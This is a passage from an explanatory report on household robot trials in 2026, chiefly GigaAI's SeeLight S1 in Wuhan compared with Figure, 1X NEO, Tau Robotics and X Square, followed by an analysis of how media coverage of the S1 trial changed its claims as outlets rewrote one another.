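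腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* describes how the test worked. Figure put toys, towels or bedding in place, after an AI model and human reviewers had checked that these objects were not in the training data for the three chores. The robot then had to do one of the following:

- Put all 13 to 15 toys away.
- Fold a towel completely and put it in a basket.
- Make a bed, with the pillows and cover in the right place and the cover smooth.

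A trial counted as a failure if the robot finished only part of a chore or if a person had to step in for safety even once. This standard is demanding because even a robot that put each toy away 96% of the time would clear all 14 in only 56% of trials (0.96¹⁴). Some of Figure's failed trials may therefore have left the room much tidier than before.

Figure's result is also more precise than GigaAI's. The 95% confidence interval for 237 successes in 420 trials is 52% to 61%, far narrower than the interval for the Maker H01 at heating food. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because trials in the same home are not fully independent. Like GigaAI, Figure ran its own test.

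The robot had learned all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new to it. Figure still calls the test "zero-shot", a term for doing something without specific training. GigaAI has not published a test like this, although a family in Wuhan would mostly want to know whether the S1 can do a practised chore in their own kitchen.

爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that Figure's new model, Helix 2.5, did as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as its predecessor did at a single site where Figure had first collected data. It also needed only half as much data to learn the chores. If GigaAI could do the same, it could avoid repeating the S1's month of on-site training in every flat.

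Figure attributes the improvement to Index, its large collection of recordings of human behaviour. A comparison model with the same design and the same training on the three chores, but without Index, succeeded only 9% of the time. The gap is strong evidence that recordings of people help, but the true benefit is probably smaller. The comparison model started from random numbers, while GigaBrain and many other robot models start from a network already trained on images and text. With that advantage, it might have done considerably better than 9%.

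Salvador (2026) points out in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that this still leaves a large gap between demonstrations and dependable housework. If a family asked for all three chores every morning and each had a 56% chance of success, all three would succeed on only 18% of mornings.

### NEO, Tau and the people behind the controls

NEO, a humanoid from the robotics company 1X, is closer to the S1 in purpose because it is meant to stay in its buyers' homes. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, so subscribing for more than 40 months costs more than buying. At the exchange rate implied by GigaAI's figures, $20,000 is about 136,000 yuan, roughly a third less than the S1's implied hardware cost.

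It is unclear whether any customer had received a NEO by early December 2026. 1X promised to ship the first orders to homes in 2026, and heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of the year as the target. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that 1X was using robots from the new factory first for its own tests, including some in homes.

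Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported in October that NEO was on sale but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. 1X describes a more limited role for operators. According to The Robot Report, an owner can book one to guide NEO through an unfamiliar chore, which gets the job done and helps the robot learn. The owner can also keep NEO out of certain rooms and have it blur people's faces.

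The same article lists opening doors, fetching items and turning off lights among the things NEO would do from the first day. But Notebookcheck found that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch, so buyers can't tell how much of the housework a remote operator would do.

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company of fewer than ten people, uses remote operators to control everything its robot does in its launch videos. 量子位's *天线宝宝”机器人上门做保洁，200元/小时，纯·人工·智能* (2026) reports that Tau offers cleaning by a humanoid for about 200 yuan an hour. In the videos, the robot mops, stops to pick up rubbish and washes its own hands, all at normal speed. Tau hopes to collect data this way and automate the work later. The number of homes it has cleaned is unknown.

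These videos suggest that a robot's body can already do a good deal of housework when a person makes the decisions, which supports the view that software is the main obstacle. They also show that autonomy can be hard to judge by eye, since the 量子位 writer learned only from the comments under them that people were steering the robot.

### The deployments compared

The table combines the details above with what GigaAI has announced for its two trials.

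| Robot or project | Body | Who lives there | Staff | Tasks | Robots | Who pays | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeLight S1, staff housing | Wheels, two arms | High-tech workers in the plan; possibly nobody in June | Unknown | Food, dishes, laundry, tables | 100 reported, but doubtful | Probably an unnamed buyer | None |
| SeeLight S1, families | Wheels, two arms | Families with children, elderly people or pets | Unknown | Housework | 100 planned | GigaAI | None; no known start |
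| X Square and 58.com | Wheels, two arms | Customers | Cleaner and engineer, plus remote help | Tidying, wiping, folding clothes | Dozens in Beijing | Customers, at about the normal price of a cleaner | Number of bookings |
| Haidian flats | Unknown | Apparently nobody | Trainers | Cups, meals, beds, cleaning | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| OneRobotics | OneRo H1 | Unknown | Unknown | Storing, tidying, fetching | Unknown | Unnamed data customer | None |
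| Figure 03 | Two legs, two arms | Probably nobody | People able to step in for safety | Toys, towels, beds | Unknown | Figure | 237 of 420 trials successful |
| NEO | Humanoid | Buyers, once deliveries begin | Remote operators by appointment | Doors, lights, fetching; more with help | Unknown | Buyers | No known success rate |
| Tau Robotics | Humanoid | Customers | Remote operators | Kitchens, bathrooms, floors | Unknown | Customers | Videos at normal speed |

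### Which "first" survives?

X Square's housework robot with arms was in Shenzhen flats two months before the S1's launch, so the S1 was not the first such robot to enter Chinese homes. It was not the first humanoid to do so either, since Shenzhen Daily calls X Square's robot a humanoid and the word fits both robots equally well. In June, AFP reported that X Square's visits were already happening and that GigaAI's family trial was planned for the autumn.

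Whether the S1 was the first general-purpose home robot depends on how many chores such a robot must do. If several are enough, X Square's robot has the better claim, because it was already tidying shoes, wiping tables and folding clothes for customers. The S1 can also heat food and load a dishwasher, which makes it more versatile in theory. But if a general-purpose robot must do most of a family's housework in an unfamiliar home, neither robot qualifies yet.

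The claim that the S1 trial was the first at this scale is unproven. A hundred S1 robots would outnumber the "dozens" that X Square had in Beijing, but X Square also had robots in Shenzhen, and the evidence that all 100 S1 robots were at work is weak. X Square's robots probably visited more homes than the S1 robots did.

The S1 was probably the first general housework robot in China to be stationed in housing, which is GigaAI's best claim to a first. X Square's robot leaves after three hours, while the S1 is meant to stay, recharge and deal with messes as they arise. GigaAI began testing it at 光谷之寓 on 31 May, and no earlier case is known in China of such a robot staying in residential flats. The Haidian robots might have started sooner, since the only known date for them is that of an article published on 26 August. GigaAI has yet to show that anyone was living with the S1.

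## How Chinese and foreign media reported the trial

Most coverage of the SeeLight S1 in May and June 2026 was rewritten, directly or indirectly, from four articles. GigaAI's chief scientist, Zhu Zheng, is a source in all four. The Wuhan newspaper Changjiang Daily published the first on 21 May, the day after the launch. 武's report for China News Service and Shen and Du's article for Global Times appeared on the weekend of 6 and 7 June, and China Daily published the fourth on 8 June.

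### May: from Changjiang Daily to the technology sites

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, based its report on Changjiang Daily's article, and technology sites then based theirs on the Post's. eWeek named both papers, so its readers could tell that the news was third-hand.

The American business magazine Fast Company very probably used the Post as a source too. Humanoid.guide's summary of Fast Company and tech360.tv's summary of the Post list the same six chores from GigaAI's video in the same order, starting with chopping vegetables and ending with opening curtains.

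The price changed as the story passed between outlets. eWeek reported that Zhu hoped to cut the robot's "hardware cost to below 100,000 yuan" by June 2027, and tech360.tv called this the "hardware price". Humanoid.guide then reported that GigaAI expected the robot to "reach stores in June 2027 at about $15,000", turning a hope about manufacturing cost into a retail price and release date. That release date is also hard to reconcile with Zhu's forecast, reported by tech360.tv, that the big commercial breakthroughs for home robots would come by 2028.

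The plan for staff housing also became less clear. While tech360.tv referred to "housing reserved for employees in hi-tech industries", Humanoid.guide referred to "employees' homes" and called the stage "internal testing".

Shared mistakes suggest which outlets copied from others. eWeek, tech360.tv and Oneindia all call Zhu the chief executive of GigaAI, but he runs only the SeeLight brand, and Huang Guan runs the company. The three sites are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so it probably came from the Post or Changjiang Daily. According to Humanoid.guide, Fast Company gave GigaAI's founding year as 2025, but the company was founded in 2023. Geekspin gave the same wrong year in June and may have taken it from Fast Company.

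### June: from one apartment to "real homes"

Wu visited "a 150-square-metre apartment" (150平方米公寓). Shen and Du more cautiously called it a "model apartment", but they used "real-home trials" in their headline. eWeek then reported that the robots were operating in "model homes", although nobody had described a second apartment. Its headline was about sending 100 robots "into homes".

Diario del Pueblo digital, the Spanish edition of People's Daily, kept only the bolder half of the Global Times headline. *El primer robot humanoide de uso general de China* (2026) reports that the robot is being tested in "entornos domésticos reales" (real home settings), but leaves out the other half, in which an expert found that robots still had to become more efficient and better at understanding people's needs.

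The number of robots stayed at 100 while their status changed:

| Outlet | Wording |
|---|---|
| tech360.tv, May | 100 robots "will be trialed" |
| 武, June | The first hundred "have moved into the community" (已进驻社区) |
| Shen and Du, June | They "have entered household testing" |
| eWeek, June | GigaAI "has deployed" them "into household environments" |

The Chinese report therefore presented the plan as a deployment before any foreign site retold it. Later versions made a smaller change by replacing "community" (社区) with "household", which suggests that somebody lives there. Robots in a "community" could be in empty flats on a housing estate.

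Stuff, a South African technology magazine, quoted the same statements by Zhu but avoided the error. It noted his promise to open trials to "real households" in the third quarter and reported that the robots would apparently start working "later this year".

AFP also reported the trial as a future event, but it wrote that GigaAI would send 100 robots to households in "central Wuhan this autumn". The company had said the trial would be in the third quarter, which is mostly summer, and had not limited it to the city centre. The word "central" may come from the usual description of Wuhan as a city in central China.

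### Other people's complaints

Shen and Du mentioned complaints from "users who tried robots' housekeeping services". Later in the same sentence they wrote that "the robot sometimes spills water", without saying which robot. eWeek reported this as "Users have also reported that the robot can spill water", in an article where "the robot" could only mean the S1. The complaints were most likely about X Square's cleaning robot. This mistake made GigaAI's product look worse, so not all the errors favoured the company.

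eWeek also changed what the roboticist Li Yonglu had said, and to whom. Shen and Du took his comments on Moravec's paradox from the magazine Vista, while eWeek wrote that he "told Global Times". It then put quotation marks around a sentence in which Shen and Du had paraphrased him in English. Li, who was probably speaking Chinese to another publication, ended up with a direct quotation that two Global Times reporters had composed.

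### Reprints of China Daily

China Daily's report spread more widely and with fewer distortions because other outlets reprinted it instead of rewriting it. People's Daily Online and the Malaysian newspaper The Star both carried it on 8 June, the latter as *Robot housekeepers set to enter China homes in trial* (2026). Asia News Network, which shares articles among Asian newspapers, ran it a day later under the names of Chen and Liu. Every version described the family trial as still planned, but these are copies of one article, so they don't confirm one another.

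The Star and Asia News Network credited the photograph of the S1 hanging out clothes differently. The Star's credit was "Provided to China Daily", which means somebody outside the newspaper supplied it, most likely GigaAI. Asia News Network's was "provided by China Daily", which could easily lead readers to think a newspaper photographer had watched the robot at work.

Geekspin rewrote the report and combined it with the May coverage. It lists both the Post and China Daily among its sources, which explains how it came to publish the June news with the timetable from May. The table lists three more changes by Geekspin and two from News Times' *Meet China's new humanoid robot* (2026), a Nigerian article on the May launch.

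| Subject | Closer to the source | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Who would collect data from homes | "The company" (Chen and Liu) | "Hubei" (Geekspin) |
| Who expects robots in wealthy districts within three years | Huang Quanzhou of the innovation center (Chen and Liu) | "GigaAI expects" (Geekspin) |
| 50,000 to 100,000 yuan | "An acceptable price range" (Chen and Liu) | What consumers "would be willing to pay" (Geekspin) |
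| Origin of the video | "A company video" (tech360.tv) | "Footage released through Chinese media" (News Times) |
| Start of the staff-housing phase | "Later this month" (tech360.tv) | "Later this year" (News Times) |

The change to "Hubei" is potentially the most misleading. Geekspin was evidently shortening Hubei Giga World Robot Co, but Hubei is also a province. A reader who missed the full name earlier in the article could conclude that the provincial government would collect recordings from inside people's homes.

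### Who makes the robot?

Media reports gave different names for the manufacturer. Gizmochina called it "Chinese robotics company GigaBrain", but GigaBrain is the name of GigaAI's series of models. China Daily named only the Wuhan company.

On the Polish technology site CHIP, Kowal (2026) wrote in *Chińczycy wiedzą, czego oczekujemy od robotów* that AgiBot had begun testing "its humanoid robot SeeLight S1" in households. Kowal cites the Global Times article, which names GigaAI instead. The error may have been a slip of memory, since AgiBot is a much better-known robot maker and Kowal puts it first in a list of China's leading humanoid companies.

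Stuff tried to look the robot up. It reported that several unrelated companies were also called GigaAI, and that the right one's website listed only the Maker H01. None of the other foreign articles describes a similar check. Stuff was less careful about its source. It credited the South China Morning Post, but its longest quotation from Zhu matches his interview with Global Times word for word.

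### What Chinese outlets emphasised

Chinese reports presented the S1 partly as a sign of industrial progress. 武 ended with Hubei's investment fund, its target for local parts and the growing number of "made in Wuhan" robots leaving the laboratory. China Daily gave more space to families. It described the exhausted working mother and the 75-year-old couple, then quoted Huang on China's ageing population and the increase in homes where both partners work.

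They also reported drawbacks. 武 included the project manager's admission that ordinary families could not yet afford such a robot, and the doubts of passers-by. The harshest comment on the robot's slowness in this coverage appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper that usually covers Chinese technology favourably. Shen and Du wrote there that the robot described in the complaints moved as if it were "deliberately dawdling over its work".

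A rewrite for Chinese readers removed much of this caution. 快科技's *全国首个家庭通用机器人登陆武汉* (2026) kept 武's list of the robot's abilities and the mention of a hundred robots in the community, but left out the high cost, the three-to-five-year wait and the sceptical residents. It also left out the reporter's order for bread and chicken wings, which took the robot eight minutes and was the only task in the article that 武 had seen it do. In the new headline, 快科技 claimed that the robot handled dishes and laundry "with ease" (轻松搞定), a phrase 武 never used.

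The business outlet 第一财经 was much more sceptical about home robots in general. In July its reporter 胡 toured the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and concluded that the technology could not yet do housework as a person does. The headline contrasts the ideal of a robot butler with the reality of robots that start by keeping children company. The co-founder of 未来不远, a company that rents out a home robot for 3,000 yuan a month, told 胡 that more than 500 households were already paying for one. If so, GigaAI's claim to have placed the first housework robot in Chinese homes looks weaker, but 胡 doesn't say when the rentals began or describe visiting any of the households.

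### What foreign outlets emphasised

Foreign sites emphasized the robot's novelty more than Chinese outlets did. Oneindia's headline called it an "AI Robot Maid" that could cook, mop and fold clothes, although neither tech360.tv nor China Daily mentions mopping in its description of the company's video. Stuff joked about the film *I, Robot* and used the subheading "Robot home invasion". According to Humanoid.guide, Fast Company called the robot a "robotic butler" and gave the supposed shop price.

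Several headlines also attributed the trial to China rather than to GigaAI. Geekspin's was "China is sending free robot housekeepers into homes", and eWeek's in May was "China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots". State-backed funds own shares in GigaAI, but the company planned to lend out the robots. Kowal was the most explicit about national competition. He wrote that China wanted to lead the world in humanoids and seemed to him to be doing so already, citing an Associated Press figure that about 85% of the humanoids made in 2025 were Chinese.

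Rivalry with the United States is a smaller part of the foreign articles than such headlines might suggest. The clearest comparison is in China Daily, which cited Morgan Stanley's forecast that China would have 302.3 million humanoids in 2050 and the United States 77.7 million. Geekspin repeated the numbers and added that the United States was "trailing well behind".

Some foreign coverage was also more cautious than the Chinese reports. News Times explained that machines struggle with laundry because cloth keeps changing shape, and that experts see the shortage of training data as the main obstacle. Humanoid.guide reported doubts about whether robots could repeat their chores safely and consistently outside supervised trials. Kowal, despite the mistake about AgiBot, discussed ageing at some length and noted that European countries are also short of carers.

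### Who saw an S1 in somebody's home?

No known report describes an independent visit to an occupied home where an S1 was working. 武 is the only named reporter known to have given the robot an order and watched it respond by carrying out the task, in what Global Times says was a model apartment. The May articles relied on Zhu's statements and the company's video. Liu Kun reported from Wuhan for China Daily, but the newspaper's account of the chores comes from a similar promotional video. Zhu also supplied the photograph in Global Times.

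None of the outsiders quoted, from the passers-by to Huang and Li, is known to have used an S1, so their comments do little to fill this gap.

Journalists had much better access to X Square's robot because they could book a visit, as Yicai Global did. The public could not book an S1, so a reporter would normally have had to ask GigaAI to see one in a home, and the company could then choose the flat, the day and the chores.

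The later evidence from the staff housing also comes from the company. The text about the S1's work at 光谷之寓, which 今日热点网 published in August, refers to the SeeLight team as "we" and quotes no resident. Its label, "Media focus" (媒体聚焦), makes it look like press coverage.
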